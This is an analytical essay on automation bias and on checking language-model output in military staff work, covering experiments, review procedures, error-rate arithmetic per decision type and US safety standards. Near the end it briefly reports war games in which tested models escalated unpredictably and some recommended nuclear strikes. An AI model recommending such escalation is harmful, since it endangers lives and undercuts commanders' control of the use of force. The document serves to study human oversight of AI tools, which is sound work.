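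*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

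People with the least background in AI switched to match the algorithm's advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But a switch could correct a mistake or introduce one, so these percentages are not error rates.

Participants also switched a few percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and came last, so the difference is weak evidence for the effect of time pressure alone.

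Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 for *What is Human in Judgment?*. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
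| Right answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, share of trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the most useful because it counts only trials in which the AI gave wrong advice. It also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, less than half as often as civilians. Their rate would be higher if it also excluded trials in which the cadet's first answer was wrong, since keeping a wrong answer that the AI confirmed does not count as a switch.

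West Point's training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues did not test that. Cadets may also have tried harder. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are unsure have more reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high, because they counted a rejection whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 524 trials in total. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all the trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer would therefore count as averse.

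The last two rows of the table show how participants responded to labels describing the adviser's testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly reacted to the label. (The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high as these, so the ratio is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' reaction as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a force that tests its tools honestly. In this experiment, however, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random under both labels, so relying on the label did not help cadets judge its accuracy.

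Kahn and colleagues describe earlier research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some US military groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how the services should use and oversee it. Such surveys measure attitudes, which may not predict how people respond to a wrong answer. Among the West Point cadets and civilians, participants' attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

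The aircraft task differs from staff work in two ways that probably make automation bias worse in staff work. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a staff officer normally reads the model's draft first. The advice was also a single word, friend or foe, without the fluent detail of a written assessment. Better tools may also make the bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

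### Do citations make readers check?

People trust an answer more when it has citations, whether or not they read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations lowered trust, which is mildly encouraging because it means some people noticed when a source had nothing to do with the answer. But a fabricated or irrelevant reference is easier to notice than a real manual paragraph that doesn't quite support the claim.

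Few readers seem to open the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on source links. Even specialists in knowledge graphs, which are diagrams of linked facts, could put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams, according to *VArify* (2026).

People can check a model's answers faster when they don't have to read the full source document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), about 110 people judged whether a model's answers were right. One group had the full source document, another had passages that software had retrieved, and a third had supporting text that a model had written. People with the full document took longest and reported the heaviest workload, and the other two groups did not score measurably worse overall.

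That result supports putting the passage beside the claim, but the overall score is a lenient measure because the researchers had made 70% of the answers correct. A participant who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, and a staff officer is mainly interested in the 30% that were wrong. Retrieved passages can also cut off an exception, as in the invented question about self-defense, and text from a model can contain a hallucination.

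Time limits seem to undermine even good tools for checking a model's output. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in a research summary to its evidence, with tasks of about 20 minutes. More than half of the participants said they lacked the time to use the interface properly. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Some thought the text was poor. Participants knew they should verify it, but they often relied on it anyway.

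These comments are participants' own accounts and may be inaccurate. Recording what people do is more reliable. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how showing a model's uncertainty affects readers, logged whether participants followed the model's links or searched the internet themselves. A force could collect the same logs from its own assistants to count how many reports went out before anyone had opened a source.

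### Pressure to produce

According to Știrile ProTV, officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster, and some of those officials broadly support its military use. Their support makes the complaint harder to dismiss as hostility to new tools. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said, according to Outlook India.

CNN's sources also thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily, but the experiments don't support youth as the explanation. In the nine-country survey of people aged 18 to 93, age made almost no difference to how often people switched. The cadets, who were 23 on average, resisted wrong advice better than civilians of about the same age. But recognizing a wing shape takes much less experience than judging a cargo list. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues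 that novices may accept wrong answers because they lack the knowledge to evaluate them, even without misplaced trust. Junior analysts may also be less willing to miss a superior's deadline. If these explanations are right, telling junior analysts to be more skeptical will help less than giving them an experienced colleague to ask.

A person with 30 minutes to check a model's output has to take some claims on trust, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* notes that accepting text quickly may just be time management. It becomes a problem when the reader has no plan for which claims to leave unchecked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reviews evidence that people may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more attention than they have.

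A unit may not notice that its checking has weakened. *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by the naval intelligence analyst Edmondson published by the CIA, argues that platforms that reward speed make careful judgment harder to sustain, and that the effect rarely appears as an immediate error. Edmondson is an experienced analyst, but he offers no measurements. If he is right, the number of errors discovered is a poor guide to how well people are checking.

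### Could an operations center review every line?

The doctrine directorate requires humans to review every line. Its director, Richard Creed, says in Stenson's article that this works only if "your people know their business". Doctrine writers do, and they also have time, since writing a manual usually takes years. They also use little of the output. In one case they kept one sentence of the three paragraphs a tool wrote.

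Suppose a language model in an operations center, where staff track events and direct units around the clock, drafts 12 summaries of 40 claims each during a 12-hour shift. At three minutes a claim, checking all 480 would take 24 hours, or the entire shift for two people. One person would need two hours to check each summary, and the events in it might be over by then.

The staff could obey the rule by reading every line, since a 600-word summary takes about three minutes to read. But reading tests only whether the summary makes sense. A center that adopted the rule without adding people would probably approve summaries as reviewed when staff had read them but not checked their accuracy.

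Other versions of the rule are more practical. The staff could verify every line that would change an order and mark the rest "unchecked" for the commander. They could also ask for shorter drafts, because verification time grows with the number of claims. A summary with ten claims takes half an hour to verify in full, but three people sharing the work could do it in ten minutes.

### People under pressure also make mistakes

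The best objection to all this is that tired people would otherwise write the draft. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, only 48% of the plans people made under stress were viable. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew wrongly overruled it.

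Trusting an automated system can also be deadly. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, a Patriot missile unit's automated system made an error, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Neither accident involved a language model, and they support only the point that a force needs to know when its tools are right.

Faster drafting can also free enough time for checking. The agent that drafts spot reports for a World Cup security task force reportedly saves about 18.5 minutes on each. At three minutes per claim, that is enough to check six claims, which may be most of what a spot report contains. The Pentagon's AI-drafted report to Congress reportedly saved 195 hours, enough to check 3,900 claims.

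The little evidence available on whether people spend the time checking is discouraging. CNN's sources described pressure to produce more and work faster. The *PaperTrail* participant who depended more on the AI also reported spending less time revising and checking than they otherwise would have.

Using a model also saves less time than it appears to. Someone who writes a report from the original documents has to read them, so part of the checking happens during the writing. Someone who receives a finished draft starts without knowing the documents. A staff college could run a fair trial in an afternoon by giving two teams the same documents and deadline, letting one team use a model, and counting the false claims in each finished report.

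### Four review procedures

The experiments bear only indirectly on the procedures that a headquarters might adopt, and they support some of them better than others.

Requiring readers to open sources has the best support. The software would not release a report until the reader had opened the passage behind each decisive claim. People rarely open sources by choice, so a requirement would change what they do. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people question an output and verify it independently. But a hurried reader can open a passage without reading it. *VArify* describes a similar limitation of "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt users before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgment first. These encourage people to think, but don't show them where the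 error is.

Two-person review takes twice as much staff time, and the gain depends on how the readers divide the work. If one of 40 claims is false and each reader checks ten at random, they have about a 44% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 50% if they don't check any of the same claims. For a decisive claim, two independent checks of the same passage may be worth more.

The readers also have to work separately, and the second should write down a verdict before seeing the first reader's. Cadets followed advice from a supposed human analyst about as often as advice from an AI, so a colleague's approval could sway the second reader as easily as the model's output.

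Putting a verifier's name on the report makes it clear who had the duty to check it. The support for this is advice from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, which recommends a responsible-AI officer in each unit, formal qualifications for operators and records of every incident. These recommendations do not come with trials. If the verifier lacks time or authority, the name mostly identifies whom to blame. Requiring the verifier to list the claims checked and the source used for each would help more.

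Seeded errors are false claims that trainers deliberately put into drafts during an exercise. They give readers practice in finding errors, which may be rare in everyday use, and they may counter the complacency that Lyell and Coiera found with consistently accurate aids. Trainers can also use them to estimate how many of the model's own errors readers missed. Suppose a team finds 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%, and also finds seven errors that the model made. If the team is equally good at finding both kinds, the drafts contained about ten of the model's own errors (7 ÷ 0.7), about three of which the team missed.

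With only 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The estimate is probably also too high, because detection software finds deliberately written errors much more easily than errors models make on their own, and the same may be true of people. Trainers could reduce this problem by using real errors from the unit's own drafts as the seeded errors.

A good score on one task is also weak evidence of performance on another. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that operators are likely to use loosely defined language-model tools for untested tasks. A team that reliably finds errors in supply summaries would need a new exercise before reviewing target descriptions.

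## What error rate can a commander accept for each kind of decision?

No public military rule appears to set a maximum hallucination rate for any kind of decision. A commander can still estimate a limit by weighing the harm of an uncaught error against the benefit of using the model. With illustrative figures, two wrong answers in 100 would be tolerable when staff look up garrison rules, but only one in 100,000 when an answer helps to choose a target. One person could test a tool against the garrison limit in a day but would need more than seven years to test it against the targeting limit.

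### Errors that get past the checks

An error that someone catches in time delays work by a few minutes, so a commander should care most about the errors left after all the checks. The residual error rate is the raw rate (the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them) multiplied by the share of errors that the checks miss. If 2% of a model's reports contain an error and the checks catch 80% of those, the residual rate is 2% × 20% = 0.4%, or two bad reports in every 500.

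The error rate should be measured per answer or report that someone may act on, and it should count only errors that could change a decision.

A better model does not lower the residual rate by as much as it lowers the raw rate if the errors it stops making are the easy ones to catch. In this invented example, the checks catch 80% of errors overall, but they do much better on obvious errors than on subtle ones:

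| Kind of error | Raw rate | Share caught | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1.5% | 95% | 0.075% |
| Subtle | 0.5% | 35% | 0.325% |
| Both | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |

Suppose a new model makes no obvious errors, and its raw error rate is 0.5%, down from 2%. Staff who still assume they catch 80% of errors will expect a residual rate of 0.1%. But the remaining errors are harder to spot, so staff catch only 35% of them, and the true residual rate is 0.325%, slightly below the old 0.4%. A force therefore has to measure its catch rate again whenever it changes the model.

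### The break-even rule

Using a model pays only if the expected harm from uncaught errors is smaller than the benefit. If r is the residual rate, H the average harm of an uncaught error and B the benefit of one use, the condition is

r × H < B, or r < B/H.

The benefit of an answer and the harm from an error need the same unit, such as hours of staff work. If a lookup saves one hour and an uncaught wrong answer takes 50 hours to correct, the highest acceptable rate of uncaught errors is 1/50, or 2%. If the harm is equivalent to 100,000 hours, the limit is 0.001%.

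A unit that uses a tool whose errors can kill has accepted some ratio of staff hours to deaths, whether or not it has calculated one. Many officers will dislike this comparison, with good reason. If the tool saves one staff hour per use and makes uncaught errors in 0.1% of uses, it is worth using only if the average uncaught error does less harm than the loss of 1,000 staff hours.

A commander can accept a higher error rate when a decision can be reversed. Suppose a wrong grid reference for a supply delivery would waste 1,000 hours if the convoy completed the trip, but nine times in ten the drivers notice the mistake on the road and turn back, which wastes 10 hours. The average loss per error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 hours, so the acceptable error rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%.

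Time pressure can raise or lower the error rate a commander can accept. It reduces checking, which leaves more errors uncaught, but it also makes a fast answer more valuable. Take a model that reads intercepted messages and warns of a rocket attack. If an attack on unsheltered troops does 100 times as much harm as moving into shelters, sheltering is worthwhile whenever the warning has more than a 1% chance of being true. A commander could sensibly shelter on warnings that prove false 19 times in 20, at least until the troops stopped taking them seriously. Firing on the suspected launch site because of the same warning would be indefensible at that error rate.

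The rule also needs a correction for human error. In the form above, it compares using the model with an alternative that has no errors, but somebody would usually do the task by hand and make some. If people's residual rate is h and their errors do as much harm as the model's, the condition becomes

r < h + B/H.

With h at 0.1% and a harm of 100,000, the limit is 0.101%, about a hundred times higher than 0.001%. When the stakes are high, the benefit term is close to zero, so the model has to be no worse than people. To apply this limit, a force needs to know how often its own staff are wrong. Such figures are rare, and the 48% viability rate from DASH-3 came from operators who were deliberately put under stress.

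### How many trials prove a low rate

If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent trials contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. A tester who runs that many trials without an error can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p.

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes 300,000. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further errors, to support the 0.1% figure.

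Someone also has to establish the right answer to each question. At three minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 150 hours and 300,000 take 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years of one person's work. To finish the larger test within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, a team would have to check 10,000 answers a day.

Measuring the raw rate and the catch rate separately saves work only if testers seed the outputs with errors, and seeded errors would probably overstate the catch rate. To show a residual rate below 0.1%, testers could show that the raw rate is below 1%, which takes 300 error-free trials, and that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of errors, which takes 30 errors, all caught. That would be 330 trials instead of 3,000, at somewhat lower confidence. But a model that is wrong 1% of the time produces only about 30 real errors in 3,000 outputs, so collecting the errors takes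 as much work as the direct test.

### A limit for each kind of decision

All the numbers in this table are estimates from the break-even rule, with the benefit of one use set at 1. The harms are rough guesses that a commander should replace. Only the last column reports official rules.

| Decision | Harm of an uncaught error | Tolerable residual rate | Error-free trials needed | Official rule that applies |
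|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up garrison doctrine | 50 | 2% | 150 | no number |
| Ordering supplies with a reserve in hand | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | no number |
| Taking a precaution after an intelligence warning | 100 | 1% | 300 | no number |
| Starting an armed operation on an intelligence report | 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | a possible death never rates below "Medium" risk |
| Choosing or approving a target | 100,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 | same |
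| Nuclear warning or launch | too large to estimate | none | not feasible | a human in the loop |

The tolerable error rates depend more on the harm figures than on anything else in the table. If speed makes the model ten times as valuable in targeting, the tolerable rate there rises to 0.01%. The supply row assumes a reserve. For a brigade without one, as in the example of the invented fuel estimate, the tolerable rate is close to that for the armed operation.

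A lookup can become a higher-stakes decision without anyone noticing. Slides from the Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) describe asking GenAI.mil to extract the material requirements from a military standard and add the item's procurement history and average cost. If an engineer checks the requirements against the standard before ordering anything, an error in them does little harm. If the answer goes straight into a contract for aircraft bolts, the same error could bring down an aircraft.

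Current tools can probably meet the error rate in the garrison row, since many published raw rates are between 1% and 10% and a user can open the cited paragraph to check it. The rate in the armed-operation row is much harder to meet. With a raw rate of 1%, the checks would have to catch 99 of every 100 errors, a far higher share than published detectors have caught.

### The US military's safety standard

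The closest thing to an official scale is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The details below come from the 2012 text, although GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended edition of September 2023 as the current one. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing, programs must assess hazards from AI under the standard.

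A program rates each hazard by the severity of the possible accident and its probability. An accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is "Catastrophic". "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Losses of $100,000 to $1 million, or an injury that costs a working day, are "Marginal", and anything smaller is "Negligible". The two ratings together give a risk level:

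| Probability, with the standard's example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

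The matrix uses the probability of an accident, which is usually much smaller than the probability of an error. If 0.4% of reports contain an uncaught error and one such error in 1,000 leads to a death, the chance of a death per report is four in a million. Under the matrix, that probability is "Remote" and the risk is Serious.

A use rated Serious is still allowed if an official with the proper authority formally accepts the risk after a representative of the users has agreed. The standard specifies who makes this decision and leaves the acceptable number of accidents to that person.

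The program also chooses how to express the accident rate, for example per flight hour or per year of service. This choice is critical for a chatbot because a low rate per answer can still mean many deaths. At one fatal error per million answers, a platform that gives ten million answers a month would cause ten deaths a month.

The probability figures are less scientific than their precision suggests. A committee chose them, according to slides from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, an association of defense companies. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world and "seemed unapproachable". There were too few levels for each to span a factor of ten, so "Remote" covers a thousandfold range. A tool that causes an accident once in 2,000 uses gets the same rating as one that does so once in 900,000. More recent NDIA slides show a working group preparing a successor, MIL-STD-882F.

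### Why the standard treats software differently

According to the Department of Defense standard, probability works badly for assessing software risk. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the record of similar pumps, but most software is specific to its application and has no such record. The standard therefore bases the required amount of analysis and testing on severity and on how much control the software has.

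A language model that drafts intelligence reports can fall under these rules even though it doesn't directly control weapons. One category covers software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, provided that the system has several independent safeguards. If an error in such software could kill someone, the program responsible for it must analyze the software's requirements, architecture and design and run in-depth safety tests. If the program leaves this work unfinished, it must record the risk as Serious, then either fund the work or have someone accept the risk. A force that rents a commercial model normally can't inspect its design, so it would often have to record the risk as Serious.

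An optional appendix bases risk on the number of safeguards instead of the error rate. If a software defect could contribute to a death, the risk it adds is High when no independent interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action) or human actions remain to prevent it, Serious when one remains, Medium with two and Low with three. This may suit language models better than a percentage, because a commander can count safeguards without running 300,000 trials. The safeguards must be independent, though, and two officers who read the same finished report without any of the underlying evidence are not independent of each other.

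The standard also ranks remedies from best to worst: removing the hazard by design, reducing it, adding engineered safety features, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when an accident could be Catastrophic or Critical. An order to "verify all AI output" and a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes are both procedures. Software that blocks a report until someone has opened the source behind each key claim is closer to an engineered feature.

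*A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis (2021)*, an MIT thesis, proposes replacing the probability in the matrix with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. This avoids relying on a probability nobody can know, but someone still has to judge how well each safeguard works.

### Rules written for AI

The Pentagon's main guide for people who test AI is the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves fuller treatment to later releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and appears to list no later guide to testing AI.

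Other documents leave acceptable error rates to each project. The Department of Defense's voluntary *Responsible AI Toolkit* marks certain questions that a project should settle before it continues, but the project defines its own measures and thresholds. A December 2024 version for generative AI adds 33 tools and a guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits the task at all, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The department's earlier interim guidance asked each component to document its risks and justify those it accepts, DefenseScoop reports.

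The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for tests in a controlled environment and suggests that tools may need system-level guardrails. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024) describes an Army aviation safety office's work to adapt the older risk process to AI.

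An error limit strict enough for targeting would rule out useful office tools, which is a good reason not to set one limit for all uses. But a project team that sets its own limit is judging its own product, and it usually wants to field that product. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require routine testing to ensure that AI meets "defined safety, security, and effectiveness parameters", but it is only a proposal, and someone would still have to define the parameters.

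Allied policies are also based on principles. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and governability. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, sets out how its armed forces should govern AI risks. Neither appears to set a numerical limit on hallucinations.

Nuclear policy is the clearest exception to case-by-case judgment. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and assessments behind it. But the promise doesn't limit how many errors the text given to that person may contain.

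### Where to draw the line

Some officials would accept no errors in consequential work. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, came close to that position in 2024. "If it's difficult to validate output," he said, "I'm very uncomfortable with this" (Breaking Defense, 2024).

A literal zero-tolerance rule cannot be verified, because no number of error-free trials can prove an error rate of zero. The military's own safety standard does not require it either. It counts a hazard as eliminated only if the accident can no longer happen, so training and warnings never qualify. A ban that applies only to machines may also shift the work to tired people who make more mistakes. Martell's condition is more useful as a rule about checking, under which a commander could refuse to act on any decisive claim from a model until someone has verified it from another source. That is demanding but possible,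 and it makes the raw error rate much less important.

Others would accept a model that is as good as the people it replaces. This standard follows from the break-even rule at high stakes, and it prevents a force from rejecting a tool for faults that its own staff share. But it depends on which people the model is compared with. A tool that beats a baseline of 48% viable plans could still produce bad plans 40% of the time, which few commanders would call safe. A two-team trial at a staff college would give a fairer baseline. Even matching the people in that trial might not be enough, because a model often can't explain where a claim came from, as a human analyst can.

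Researchers at Georgetown's CSET favor limits that vary with the task. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision aid, and that units be certified repeatedly. Probasco and colleagues want developers to restrict models to a defined set of tested tasks, with additional scrutiny for predictions about human behavior.

This position fits the arithmetic best, but an error limit on one task doesn't control what happens when the answer is used for another. A limit also makes no sense for some outputs, including forecasts. Probasco and colleagues compare the enemy's next move to a coin toss, because no amount of data removes all the uncertainty. A sound forecast of where a battalion will go can therefore turn out wrong without being a hallucination. The limit should instead apply to the facts used to make the forecast, such as the battalion's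 current position, and staff should score the forecasts separately over time.

The strictest proposals exclude models from certain decisions. Solomon, in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, would bar a language model from independently initiating, approving or executing the use of force, the choice of targets, changes to the rules of engagement or crisis plans. She cites war games in which every major model tested escalated unpredictably and some recommended nuclear strikes. A hallucination rate would not measure that danger, because a model can recommend escalation without stating anything false.

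The sample sizes are another argument for exclusion. If a decision requires a residual rate of 0.001%, and no force can run 300,000 trials on each new version of a model, then no force can know whether the tool is safe enough. A force should not have to prove that the tool is dangerous before excluding it.

Solomon's rule would still allow a model to draft a target nomination, as long as an officer of at least O-5 rank (a lieutenant colonel or Navy commander) approves it and the software logs the prompt, the output and a short justification. The log would help investigators, but the officer's approval would not verify the draft.

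A narrower rule would allow models to raise doubts about a target but never to supply the grounds for a strike. If a model wrongly flags a building on the target list as a possible school, the strike is delayed while someone checks a photograph. If it misses a school, the staff are no worse off than without it, provided they don't relax their own checks. Automation bias makes that hard. Still, a model with the same error rate does far less harm when it raises doubts than when it justifies strikes, so this is probably the best use of a language model in targeting.

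### Errors that arrive together

Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two tools each write 10,000 supply reports a year, and ten of each tool's reports contain an uncaught error, a rate of 0.1%. With the first tool, ten depots each lose one delivery, in different months. With the second, a single outdated table makes ten depots under-order fuel for the same attack, which fails. If each lost delivery counts as 1,000 units of harm and the failed attack as 1,000,000, the second tool does 100 times as much harm as the first at the same error rate.

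The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that many machine-learning systems make mistakes in no predictable pattern, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. It therefore recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. In worst-case tests, red teams search for failures and use each result to choose the next question.

Correlated errors also weaken the statistical proof. The rule of dividing three by the error rate to set the number of trials assumes that the trials are independent. If testers draw 3,000 questions from only 30 manuals, and a fault in a manual spoils every answer about it, the test has closer to 30 independent trials. An error-free result would then support a limit of about 10%, not 0.1%. If an adversary plants falsehoods, they may affect the very questions that staff ask in a crisis, and a random sample of peacetime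 questions would not reveal them.

Checks can also fail together. Since 1968, US design criteria have limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions. Engineers can't measure a rate that low by testing, so they calculate it from the small failure rates of separate safety devices, which is valid only if the devices fail independently. A staff section can't combine error rates this way for a model, a second model trained on much of the same text, and a reviewer who has read only the first model's draft, because their errors aren't independent.

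Independent evidence is far more valuable than a second reading from the same source. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made US warning displays show Soviet missiles on their way. A second display fed by the same chip would have shown the same false attack, but officers compared the displays with the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack, and stood the forces down.

Error rates are still useful despite this objection, because a tool whose average error rate is too high should not go into service, whatever its worst case. But a tool that passes needs further limits, and a commander can set some of them without statistics. For example, if ten brigades rely on one assistant's figure for a bridge's load limit, one of them can send an engineer to inspect the bridge before the other nine cross.
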